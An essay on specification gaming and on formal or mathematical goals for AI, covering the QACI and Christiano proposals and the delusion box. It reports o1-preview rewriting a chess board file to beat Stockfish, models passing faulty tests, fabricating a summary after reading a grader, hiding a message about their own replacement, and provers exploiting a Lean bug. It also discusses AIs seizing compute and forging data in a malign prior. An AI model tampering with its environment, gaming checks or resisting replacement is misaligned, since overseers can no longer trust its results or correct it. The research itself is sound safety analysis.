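In early 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, told seven language models (Time, 2025) to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Fortune (2025) reported that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line, which also let them run programs and change files. They could also write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before each move.

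Palisade ran hundreds of chess games with each model between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to get around the rules in 37% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, according to a Time report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "chess"*. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then rewrote the file storing the position, and its opponent, Stockfish, resigned.

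Only o1-preview won this way, in 6% of its games, according to Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, so about one attempt in six worked. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after the researchers added prompts nudging them towards it. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, on Chess.com, adds that some models couldn't work out how to do it and that the release version of o1 didn't try.

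The rates also seem to depend on details of the setup. In an earlier trial that The Decoder described, o1-preview tampered with the game in all five runs. At a rate of 37%, that would happen less than 1% of the time, so either the model or the test had probably changed. Palisade suspected that the word "powerful" in the prompt was enough to trigger the behavior.

Fortune describes two methods, which fit different readings of "win at chess". Some models ran Stockfish themselves and copied its moves. This would be cheating in a tournament, but every move is legal and the position on the board improves, so the method serves a goal about positions. The other method, rewriting the board file, serves only a goal that refers to the file or to the recorded result. The 37% figure includes every kind of attempt, so it is an upper limit on how often o1-preview altered the game itself when it could have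 played on.

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected that it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to speak of cheating when a model solves a task with the moves available to it. Xataka On considers it more plausible that nobody had properly told the models to stick to legal chess moves. Bergstrom's objection to the word is fair, and we can't easily conclude that the models wished to deceive. But as his objection implies, the moves available to the model included changes to files. This matters for mathematical goals because the possible outcomes extended beyond chess positions, even though the instruction mentioned only a game. The experiment shows how some models interpreted an ambiguous instruction, but not what a system with a goal about chess positions would do with the same command line.

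### Does training on tasks make this more common?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls the chess experiment a single toy setting and tests models in eight settings. It defines specification gaming as behavior that scores well but that the model's developers or users didn't intend. In one setting, the model gets a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. The model can enter a command to withdraw, or it can submit code that passes every test, including the wrong one. Another setting asks for a summary of an article, but the file is empty and the scoring program only checks that an answer exists in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then made up a summary.

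Every leading model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the study compared four pairs of open models before and after it. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Averaged across the models, it rose by 43% in settings without programming and by 301% in settings with it. Explicitly telling models not to exploit the setting, or allowing them to give up, lowered the rates but didn't bring them to zero.

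Part of the increase comes from greater skill, since some of the earlier models got stuck in the harder settings before they had anything to exploit. The pair with the smallest increase is also unusual, because its "before" model had already learned from the written reasoning of models with reinforcement training. Still, three ordinary pairs from three different developers all showed increases of at least 56%, which is reasonable evidence that the training contributes.

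Much of this gaming is compatible with an output goal. A program that passes a faulty test is a string that scores well, and the model can return it without affecting anything else. The email setting comes closer to the behavior that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. In it, the model sorts a user's messages into ones to read and ones to ignore, and one message recommends replacing the model with a better assistant. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how much more often models hid that message than a similar one about replacing a different assistant. A model that hides it affects what a person knows, and perhaps its own chance of staying in use. But the highest average rates of gaming came from a programming setting, a multiple-choice setting and one in which the model could log invalid sales to reach a quota.

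### Proofs as rewards

Theorem proving is the closest that current training comes to a purely mathematical task. Researchers do much of this work in Lean, a programming language in which people and programs can write mathematical statements and proofs. For example, to prove that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n, a user writes the claim in Lean and then builds a proof with commands called tactics. One tactic might introduce p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Lean then displays what is left to prove, such as that p is larger than n. This is true because any prime up to n divides n!, so it can't also divide n! + 1.

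The tactics together produce a proof term, a data structure that contains the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean's kernel checks that the term is valid, regardless of how anyone found it. Users mark gaps in proofs with the word "sorry", and a strict check rejects any proof that relies on such a gap or on extra axioms.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to find proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts. At each step, a network takes as input the facts established so far and the remaining goals, and proposes tactics. A search program tries the promising ones until Lean accepts a proof or time runs out. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof of twelve tactics in sequence scores −12. When a proof splits into branches, only the longest one counts.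 If the first three tactics split the problem into two parts that need five and nine more, the score is −3 − 9 = −12 rather than −17.

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had translated into the formal language Lean, so a language model turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these over roughly 80,000 days of processor time. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a second system for geometry, it scored at the level of a silver medallist.

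AlphaProof's score depends only on its tactics and Lean's rules, much as an output goal requires. But we can learn little from this about how an AI with an output goal would behave, because AlphaProof can only write tactics and couldn't seize a data centre even if that would help it. Physical computers also calculated and stored its rewards, so its training couldn't separate an output goal from the goal of getting a high score stored. The chess models could change files, but their instruction didn't specify an output goal, and their training had covered many kinds of tasks, also with physically computed rewards. A clean test would need a system that has a real opportunity to tamper and is known to have an output goal, and none of these systems is known to have an output goal.

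The checker can fail too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one tactic report success although the theorem had never passed the kernel in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, another system trained with reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that such provers will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for a claim about every loophole, but they show that a string can satisfy a checking program without proving anything. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

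### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel would guarantee only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody has to translate the intended claim into Lean, and Lean's conventions can change the meaning of a formula that looks right on paper. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a faulty definition by a contributor to a collection of 7,559 formal statements that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere maintain. The contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and wrote that the i-th coefficient is odd for every natural number i. But every polynomial has the coefficient 0 for all powers above its degree, and 0 is even. No polynomial fitted the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true.

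Errors like this are common even when experts check the statements. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrections, 252 of them for mistakes in translating a clear and accurate source. An audit of 100 of its statements found 14 that didn't match their sources. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from this leading journal. People formalised one statement from each paper and reviewed the results, and language models then found mistakes in 11 of them. In 7 other cases, the original paper left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The same source reports 511 corrections to the *Formal Conjectures* collection by 2 October 2026.

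Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for errors in five widely used collections of test problems. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible defects and certified 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample. These numbers aren't error rates, because the same problem may appear in several versions of a collection. The researchers also corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers that had solved none of the originals then solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions, so the errors had made the provers seem less capable than they were.

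An error in formalizing a statement makes a prover look better only if it weakens the claim. Of the 14 unfaithful statements in the *Formal Conjectures* audit, 7 had minor changes that left the problem at least as hard, 4 were unprovable and 3 were too weak. But weak statements are easier to prove, so they can make up a larger share of the successes than of the problems. Suppose 3 of 100 open conjectures are trivial as formalized, and a prover solves all 3 along with 5 of the other 97. Then 3 of its 8 proofs leave the original conjecture open.

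The problem may be worse when one system writes both the formal statement and the proof. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, March 2026) describes a test of Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced verified proofs for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements had the right meaning. The online write-up is informal and has not been peer reviewed, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

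### Erdős problem 124

Aristotle had already been the subject of a public argument about what it had proved. A website collects the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Number 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on a Lean version of this problem from the *Formal Conjectures* collection and got a complete proof within hours.

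In Nguyễn and Buzzard's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a chat thread among Lean users, Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the formal statement before everyone got excited. Alexeev believed that it was faithful to the problem on the website, and even somewhat stronger. But Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether sums of terms from a sequence reach every whole number. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left the hypothesis out of two.

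Aristotle proved the problem as Erdős had worded it, though Erdős had meant something harder. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the episode as a misformalisation that Aristotle exploited. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The weakness therefore came from Erdős's wording and not from the translation into Lean. Errors in the source are rare in the collection's records, accounting for only 16 of the 291 corrections.

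Formal statements have also worked as intended. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, *Formal Conjectures* already contained a statement of the conjecture, and a formal proof confirmed that the counterexample refuted it. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has resolved nine Erdős problems from the collection. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that took two research papers on Erdős problems and produced complete Lean proofs of all seven target theorems, with 258 lemmas and theorems proved in the process. People had supplied the target statements in a separate file.

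Provers can also help find faulty statements. *h1* (2026) lists eight results that a prover obtained from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, two of them only after a correction to the statement. The maintainers of the collection regularly run AlphaProof on their own conjectures and inspect whatever it proves or disproves, mostly to catch mistakes. After several attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978, the website changed the wording of the original question. Checking statements with a prover works partly because mathematicians have a rough idea of how hard a problem should be, so a short proof of a famous conjecture makes them reread the statement.

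## Can human values be turned into a purely mathematical goal?

Mathematicians can notice a faulty formal version of a famous conjecture because they already know roughly what it should say, but nobody has a comparable statement of what is good for people. Researchers who hope to build a formal goal therefore specify human values indirectly. They define a process that would work the values out, such as a person thinking for a very long time, and make the goal depend on the result. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. Pablo's wiki entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

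Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has a simple version, in which the utility of a possible world w is

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

This gives every world a number, as a utility function should, but it isn't a formal goal yet because "I", "judge" and "idealised" are ordinary English words that still need mathematical definitions.

### Christiano's hypothetical person

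The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to supply the definitions in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises his proposal as combining a mathematical model of one human brain with a precisely specified environment for that brain.

Nobody knows how to emulate a human brain, but a mathematical definition can include a model of a person without a working emulation. Researchers could record a great deal of data about one person's brain and define the model as the programs that would reproduce those data, with more weight on the simpler ones. The data determine which programs these are, even though finding them might take more computation than anyone will ever have.

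The environment is imaginary too. The definition gives the modelled person an enormously powerful computer and as much time as they want. They can study ethics, run simulations and check their reasoning for mistakes. Nobody has to build any of this, because it is all part of one long mathematical expression.

In Christiano's version, the process returns a single number rather than a utility function, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. This resembles the goal of making the Riemann hypothesis true, which was useless because it gave every act the same expected utility. But here the hypothetical person can study the AI's program. If they return 0.9 when the program behaves well and 0.1 when it behaves badly, the number depends on what the AI, as an abstract function, chooses.

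One reader warned that an AI that can influence the number might choose its behavior so that the hypothetical person settles on something easy to maximize. Christiano answered that the process should start without any input from the AI, and that the person would begin to reason about the AI only once they were capable enough to do so safely.

Another reader argued that if philosophers can work out what is good, they should do it here, and compared the plan to fighting global warming by building a city on the Moon devoted to the problem. Christiano wanted to delegate the work because people under threat of catastrophe have little time for philosophy, while the hypothetical person has plenty. He claimed only that his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Its precision also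 let people make precise objections. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he wouldn't have wanted anyone to run an AI with this goal.

### How QACI points to a person

In 2023 Tamsin Leake co-founded Orthogonal, a non-profit research organisation, to work on formal goals. Its main proposal, set out in *the QACI alignment plan*, is the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). QACI replaces Christiano's record of a brain with an ordinary computer file.

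In the physical part, someone generates a very large random file on a computer, and a person looks at it. The file will contain only noise, so nothing more needs to happen. If it had contained a readable question, the person would have spent about a week on the question and saved an answer. The mathematical part defines what that answer would have been. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* gives the full definition in five steps.

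It starts with a prior, which gives a weight to each hypothesis about what the universe is like. A hypothesis α specifies a starting state for a universal quantum computer, which determines a universe's laws and history. The weights fall slowly over a history. For example, step n gets a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)², so the thousandth step counts for a millionth as much as the first. If the weight halved at every step instead, the thousandth would count for about 10^−301 as much, and a universe as old as ours would hardly count.

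The definition then has to find the question file, q, in these universes. Let f be a program that takes a complete description w of a universe at one moment and splits it into a string and everything else. Let g be a program that puts the two parts back together. If f returns q, it has found the file, and g can build a universe that contains some other string in its place. Leaving out some details, each pair of programs gets the weight

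weight(f, g) = simplicity(f, g) × time weight(w) × average of (shared past ÷ running time)

where the average runs over all the strings that could replace q. "Shared past" measures how much history the altered universe has in common with the original, and "running time" is the number of steps that the two programs take. The simplicity term rules out cheating. A program could "find" q in any memory chip by reading what the chip holds and flipping the right bits, but the list of bits to flip would be about as long as the file, so the program would get almost no weight.

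The formula also contains two long strings of observations, one from before the researchers generated the question file and one from after. These might include a copy of Wikipedia. A hypothesis counts only to the extent that programs can find both strings in it, with the question before the second string. This is how the formula picks out our universe and a period within it.

The third step replaces q with a question q′, such as "return a good scoring of actions". Next, the formula looks for an answer in the future of the altered universe. The person attaches a signature of about two billion bits to the answer, calculated from the answer and the question by a function that takes a lot of computation. (One reader could see no purpose for cryptography here. Without it, the search would turn up any short string that happened to lie around.) For each possible answer π, the formula adds up the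 weights of all the ways to find it:

Q(π) = Σ weight of each way to find [signature of π and q′, followed by π]

The fifth step reads the answer as a piece of mathematics. It should define a function u that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. An action's final score is

Score(a) = Σ W(h) · Σ Q_h(u) · u(a)

Here h is a complete hypothesis about the universe, including where the observations and the question are located in it, and W(h) is its weight. Q_h(u) is the share of the answers under h that define the function u. The AI's task is to return the highest-scoring action it can find. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the plain average with a bargaining rule called Rose, because it might give scoring functions less power to threaten one another.

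### One pass in a universe of seven bits

Suppose a universe consists of seven cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The first three cells hold the researchers' observation, 101. A machine writes a random question, 01, into cells 4 and 5, and a "person" then writes a two-bit answer into cells 6 and 7. The first bit of an answer is the score of action L, and the second is the score of action R. The formula must compute what the person would have written if the question had been 10.

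There are three hypotheses. Under A (weight 0.45), the person flips both bits of the question. Under B (weight 0.30), the person always writes 10. Under C (weight 0.25), the person flips the bits, but the first three cells hold 000. For simplicity, every successful search gets the same weight and answers need no signature.

| Hypothesis | Observation found? | Universe with the new question | Answer | Adds to L | Adds to R |
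|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.45) | Yes | 101 10 00 | 01 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B (0.30) | Yes | 101 10 00 | 10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C (0.25) | No | None | None | 0 | 0 |

R scores 0.45 and L scores 0.30, so the AI returns R. A and B agree about everything that really happened, since the person answers 01 with 10 under both. They disagree only about the question that nobody asked, so the prior determines whether R or L scores higher.

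The toy universe also shows why the file has to be large. The string 01 also occurs by accident in cells 2 and 3, as part of the observation. If the search gives both places equal weight, half of A's weight goes to a universe where the new question has replaced the wrong cells. The person there still reads 01 and answers 10, which favours L. The totals become 0.525 for L and 0.225 for R, and the AI returns the wrong action. A random 40-bit file would have about a one in a trillion chance of matching any given 40 cells, and the real file would have billions of bits.

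### From one week to a long reflection

A week is too short to decide how an AI should act on behalf of everyone, so the person can return an expression that contains another interval, with notes on their progress as the new question. Leake imagines large networks of such intervals, so that if an accident prevents the person from answering in one of them, later copies can notice the missing answer and carry on. The person can also include mathematical expressions that no real computer could evaluate, and the next copy receives the results. The AI never writes a question, so it lacks the obvious opportunity to manipulate the person.

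The simplest AI for the job returns one action, perhaps a single computer command, and then stops. Leake expects this command to build and launch a better AI. The goal is close to an output goal, because the score of each possible output is a mathematical fact. Leake still expects that an AI able to reach the outside world would take it over to get more computing power for estimating the scores, so the plan needs a strong box that lets out only the chosen action. The argument for QACI therefore depends on what a high-scoring action would do to the world, and gives no reason to expect the AI to leave the world alone.

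### Why a file and not a diamond?

A more obvious plan would be to find the concept of human welfare inside a trained network and make that the goal. In *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, Leake (writing as carado, 2023) objects that such concepts break as an AI learns and revises its ontology, so a goal attached to one of them may later stop being right. Leake wants a goal that, from some point onwards, stays right however much the AI changes. Leake proposes testing a goal by asking whether a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions if given that goal. Orthogonal treats designing an AI that pursues such a goal in worlds like ours as a second project.

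When a reader suggested first trying QACI on something easier, such as making as many diamonds as possible, one of Orthogonal's researchers replied that diamonds are harder. A definition of diamonds has to keep working even if physics turns out to be different from what we believe. A file only has to be sufficiently unlikely to occur by chance, and it can then be used to locate a person. If that person wanted diamonds, QACI would produce an AI that makes diamonds.

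This is partly convincing, because we can calculate how unlikely a random string is to turn up by accident, and there is no similar calculation for a definition of "diamond". But the file is only useful for reaching the person's answer, and changing a file in an imaginary universe is harder than finding it. The program g could replace the question and also change something else in the room, as long as f reverses the extra change when it reads the universe back. Leake concedes that this may give f and g too much freedom. The "shared past" term is meant to limit that freedom, but nobody has shown that it limits it enough.

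### Can mathematics drift, and can morality fit into it?

Some readers doubted that mathematics is any more stable than other concepts. One argued that an AI might revise its mathematical foundations along with its physics, and that human experts still disagree about those foundations. A reply can start from Leake's dialogue, in which the formula has its value in "platonic perfect true math" and the AI only has beliefs about that value. A chess engine that looks further ahead may change its estimate of a position, but the position's value stays the same. Disputes about foundations also rarely affect what a given program returns after a given number of steps. The formula goes beyond finite calculations, because it adds up infinitely many terms and uses simplicity weights that no program can compute exactly. Still, its terms mostly concern programs and whole numbers, and even many nominalists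 accept that questions about these have definite answers.

The objection is stronger when applied to the AI, which has to keep interpreting the symbols the same way while it rewrites much of its own thinking. Giving the formula a fixed meaning doesn't guarantee this, and nobody knows how to train a system to have even a simple output goal.

Another common complaint is that morality can't be compressed into a formula. One reader said that his own moral judgement relies on fuzzy pattern recognition, which simple mathematics can't capture. Blindly following a formula wouldn't keep him good, so he didn't expect it to work for an AI. This would be a strong objection to a list of moral axioms, but QACI doesn't compress anyone's morality. The person's judgement stays in their brain, and the formula only has to locate the brain's effects, so it can be short even if the judgement is complex.

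In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that an advanced AI shouldn't have a utility function at all, because ethicists have proved that certain plausible judgements about populations can't all be true together. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100. Adding another 1,000 people with worthwhile lives at a welfare of 10 harms nobody, so it seems to make things no worse. Bringing all 2,000 to a welfare of 60 raises the total and removes the inequality, which seems better. If we repeat these steps with ever poorer lives, we arrive at a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and have to call it better than the original thousand. Most people reject that conclusion, but no ranking can do so while respecting all the other judgements.

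In QACI, the person would face the same theorems during their week and would have to give something up. The theorems are a problem for exact rankings, but mathematics can also express a partial ranking or a set of rankings with different weights. QACI combines many scoring functions, but averaging them produces one exact ranking of actions, so Eckersley's point still applies to the result.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* notes that Christiano's proposal assumes consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, and suggests this is mainly because it is the easiest ethical theory to teach a computer. QACI is somewhat more flexible because it scores actions. A person who thinks promises are binding regardless of the consequences could give a score of 0 to every action that breaks one.

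### Who gets to answer?

Orthogonal acknowledges that QACI gives power to whoever sits in front of the file. Leake argues that a reasonable person would ask for something like a world in which philosophy can continue and all people can reflect on their own values, rather than force everyone to watch the most popular television show of 2023. QACI would then lock in only the person's deepest commitments, such as never wanting everyone to suffer, and leave the rest open.

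This works only if the person is reasonable, and there is no way to check that within the formula. An early reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that a village fool would fail, and asked how we could know that ordinary intelligence is enough. In the comments on *25 min talk on metaethical.ai with questions from Stuart*, which presents another formal proposal, a reader worried that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and on the status contests they take part in. Some of those contests make people want to keep their views fixed rather than reflect further. The same reader liked Christiano's design for assuming less about what morality is, but this also makes the design depend more on the person. Two decent people might also reach different conclusions after the same amount of thought, and QACI would adopt whichever one it located.

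A character in Leake's dialogue asks whether the hypothetical person might go mad on realising that they exist only in an AI's hypothesis. Another character replies that some people understand the idea well enough to act sensibly anyway, and offers herself as an example.

Longer reflection also creates more chances for something to go wrong. If one interval in 10,000 goes wrong, a network of 100,000 intervals will contain about ten bad ones. An accident leaves a blank or garbled answer, which later copies can easily discard. But somebody might also launch a hostile AI during one of the hypothetical weeks, which Leake lists as an unsolved problem. Redundancy helps much less against such an AI, because it could write an answer that looks better than the person's own.

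### Pursuing a goal that nobody can compute

No computer could evaluate QACI's formula, which covers the histories of all computable universes. Christiano's supporters usually answered this objection by arguing that an AI can reason about a process's result without running it, just as people can discuss what a wise person would decide without simulating anyone. Leake gives the example of guessing whether somebody is thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. An exact answer might require the entire history of the universe, but anyone who knows him can make a good guess. Leake adds that the AI could also consult people, so it should be able to do at least as well as they can.

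The suggestion about consulting people fits poorly with a boxed AI that returns one action. Such an AI would have to rely on the observations it already has. These could include a great deal about human beings, so in principle it could still make good guesses. But an AI that understood nothing of the formula would expect the same score from every action and choose arbitrarily.

More computation would usually improve the guesses, which recreates Minsky's scenario. A reader of Christiano's proposal warned that an AI might consume the universe to work out what the hypothetical person would say. Christiano later raised a related concern, that an AI might become able to gain power before it could reason about so abstract a definition. It would then understand its goal poorly when its actions started to matter.

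Another critic said that a good alignment plan should work gradually, with a dial that people can turn up just far enough. He thought QACI would need a strongly superintelligent AI to work at all. A researcher at Orthogonal replied that the group had changed QACI to score actions instead of whole worlds, so that a weaker AI could return something modest, such as readable advice or a textbook. This helps if the person gives modest actions high scores and the AI can tell. But a weak AI might misjudge the scores and return something drastic, and the formula has no penalty for acting on a bad guess.

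### Other minds in the prior

The hardest objection concerns the prior. Solomonoff induction, a well-known ideal method of prediction, considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the simpler ones. *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, a later post by Leake, calls its prior "famously malign". Some fairly simple programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent beings. These beings could work out that somebody elsewhere will use such a prior to make an important decision. They could then fill their own universe with the data to be explained, followed by whatever would lead to the decision they want.

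This trick can work in the seven-bit universe. Hypothesis C had no effect because its first cells held 000. Suppose C's inhabitants know about the search. They write 101 in those cells, put 01 in the question cells and arrange for every answer to be 10. C's weight of 0.25 now goes to action L, which beats R by 0.55 to 0.45, even though the inhabitants never touched the AI or the researchers.

The post *QACI* calls these deliberate forgeries "adversarial" mislocations and accidental matches "naive" ones. The correct matches may outweigh the accidental ones because those pull the result in different directions, whereas forgeries all pull it in the same direction. Distant aliens could make the forgeries, or the AI itself could, by filling its future with fake questions and answers to make its task easier.

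QACI has several defences against them. For each pair of programs, the search considers only the universe-states with the highest time weight, which should favour the real answer over copies made later. The interval has to come before the AI's launch, so the AI's own later forgeries shouldn't count. The observations make our universe harder to imitate, and the bargaining rule might limit what threats can achieve. These measures are reasonable, but Leake and Persson don't prove that they are enough. Leake also asks for help from someone who knows more physics. If every quantum outcome happens in some branch of the universe, an alien AI might produce every possible file by generating random bits, and uniqueness might then give no protection.

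Leake came to regard the malign prior as a central question in designing goals. *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* suggests replacing the prior over programs with one over what the user believes. By default, the user is uncertain about every statement, changes their mind slowly and tends towards logical consistency without fully reaching it. The user can also add claims about themselves, such as that they would repeat a text word for word with a probability of 0.9 if asked to. The AI would predict the user's reflections from these beliefs, without considering universes full of scheming aliens.

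This is a sketch, and Leake calls much of it "pseudomath". One version weights sets of logical rules by simplicity. Leake notes that this comes close to weighting programs by length, which would bring back the original problem.

### Is the formula purely mathematical?

By the test from the chess example, a goal is mathematical if none of its terms refers to a physical thing. QACI passes this test because its formula contains the question file and the observations as strings of bits, written out in full. Unlike the chess AI that overwrites its board file, an AI with this goal would gain nothing by tampering, since even destroying every copy of the question file on Earth would not change the score of any action.

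Yet the formula is useful only because of physical events: somebody generated that string, and a person was waiting to read it. Similarly, a telephone number's digits are fixed, but they reach a particular person only because of how a company connected the lines. In QACI, the events that connect the formula to a person are in the past, so the AI can't change them. However, if the researchers pasted the wrong file into the formula, it would still give every action a definite score. Accidental matches and forgeries would determine those scores, and the AI would pursue them just the same.

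The AI's criterion for success is therefore mathematical, but its builders' success depends on an event in our history and on whether the prior includes our universe, or a good enough approximation to it, among the worlds it represents as programs. The formula protects the goal from later tampering, but not from having pointed to the wrong thing from the start.

Such a mistake would be hard to find. Nobody can compute QACI's score for even one realistic action, so researchers would have no warning sign like a suspiciously short proof. *QACI* suggests that researchers might be able to experiment with locating data, and small artificial universes would be a good place to start. A reader of that post asked for concrete examples of how the question and the AI would correspond to anything measurable.

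Leake considers an extension that would fail the test altogether. It would replace the fixed observations with a function that fetches pages from the internet when the AI asks for them. Each page would stay the same after the AI first looked at it, so the AI could treat the whole internet as one unchanging object. But the contents would depend on physical servers, and anyone who edited a page before the AI looked at it would change the formula's value. A term in the goal would therefore refer to the world again. Leake doubts the idea is workable, for security reasons.

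### The agenda since 2023

When it launched in 2023, Orthogonal expected significant progress within "months to years". In March 2026, Leake's Alignment Forum profile still listed Leake as the organisation's co-founder and head of research. In April 2026, the list of posts under the name carado began with the one on the benign prior, ahead of the 2023 formalisation. So the public discussion had moved from the details of the formula to one of its assumptions. This is weak evidence about how much work continues, because Orthogonal publishes mainly on its own website.

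QACI took several ideas from PreDCA, Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for an AI that works out who launched it, infers that person's utility function and then helps them. Kosoy's team is developing a general mathematical theory of learning agents, an approach Leake considered too slow when designing QACI. ALTER (2025), a research organisation that had supported the team, reported that the team had become a separate organisation with new funding.

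The AI that would pursue the formula is the least public part of the plan. Leake considers work on it dangerous because the same methods could give a powerful AI any other goal, and asks people with promising ideas to get in touch privately instead of publishing them.

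## Why hold that only things in the world matter?

If nobody had ever read the question file, QACI's formula would still score every action, but the scores would be useless. People who want goals to be about the world often start from cases like this. Someone with malaria wants the parasites out of his blood, and a formula, a proof or a hospital record matters to him only if it helps remove them.

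That is an argument from purpose. Advocates of world-directed goals also argue that an agent with the wrong kind of goal will deceive itself, and that symbols alone don't determine what they stand for. The three arguments have different targets, so each needs to be tested separately.

### What people want from a machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked his readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. Neuroscientists would stimulate their brains so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while they actually floated in a tank. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that we care about what we actually do as well as how it feels. A malaria researcher has a further reason to refuse, because the machine could make her believe she had found a cure while her patients stayed ill.

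In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard gives a more ordinary example. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are in the kitchen and, since he can't hear them, that they are resting. He judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid any delusion about how they are.

One objection is that people may refuse Nozick's machine because they are attached to the lives they have. If you learned that you had spent your whole life in the machine, you might hesitate to unplug. The researcher's case is less open to this objection. Her own life might feel the same whether she cured her patients or only believed that she had, but given the choice, she would still want to cure them.

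Mathematicians who value theorems of no practical use are only an apparent counterexample, because what they can gain or lose is knowledge of the theorems. The theorem that there are infinitely many primes was true before there were any people, and it would still be true if a mathematician who loves it had never learned it. She values more than the feeling of understanding it, since she wouldn't accept a machine that gave her that feeling while she stared at nonsense. Understanding a valid proof is an event in the world, although whether the proof is valid is a mathematical matter.

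She might also value the theorem's truth for its own sake. Her choices could never reveal this, because the theorem's truth adds the same constant to every outcome, as the truth of the Riemann hypothesis did. The argument therefore can't establish that only things in the world matter. But designers need only the weaker claim that people build machines to get results in the world. A laboratory that wanted a proof by 31 December wouldn't be satisfied to learn that the abstract computer M returns one if nobody ever ran M.

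This gives us a standard for judging an AI, but it doesn't tell us which goal to install. It does mean that anyone who proposes a mathematical goal has to explain how the output will lead to the result. Nozick's example counts against machines whose goals concern only what reaches their sensors. It doesn't favour either side here, because it contrasts the world with experience, and an experience is itself an event in the world.

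### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalizes such a machine as a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which transforms the environment's observation before the agent receives it. At first the program passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always returns the best possible reading.

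Their agents are versions of AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and that no real computer could run. One version learns from a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. Let P be the probability that it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, because the box can supply a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

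P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If it expects an average of 0.6 from honest work, the threshold is about 71%, and exploring its surroundings can make it that sure.

Another version has a goal that it recognises from its observations, and the goal's value halves with every step of delay. Suppose real success takes ten steps, while the box can produce the observations that count as success in three. This agent uses the box once P is above 2^(3 − 10), which is less than 1%. An agent that values correct predictions also uses the box, because it can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that values new knowledge avoids using the box constantly, since doing so would cut it off from the more complex environment outside.

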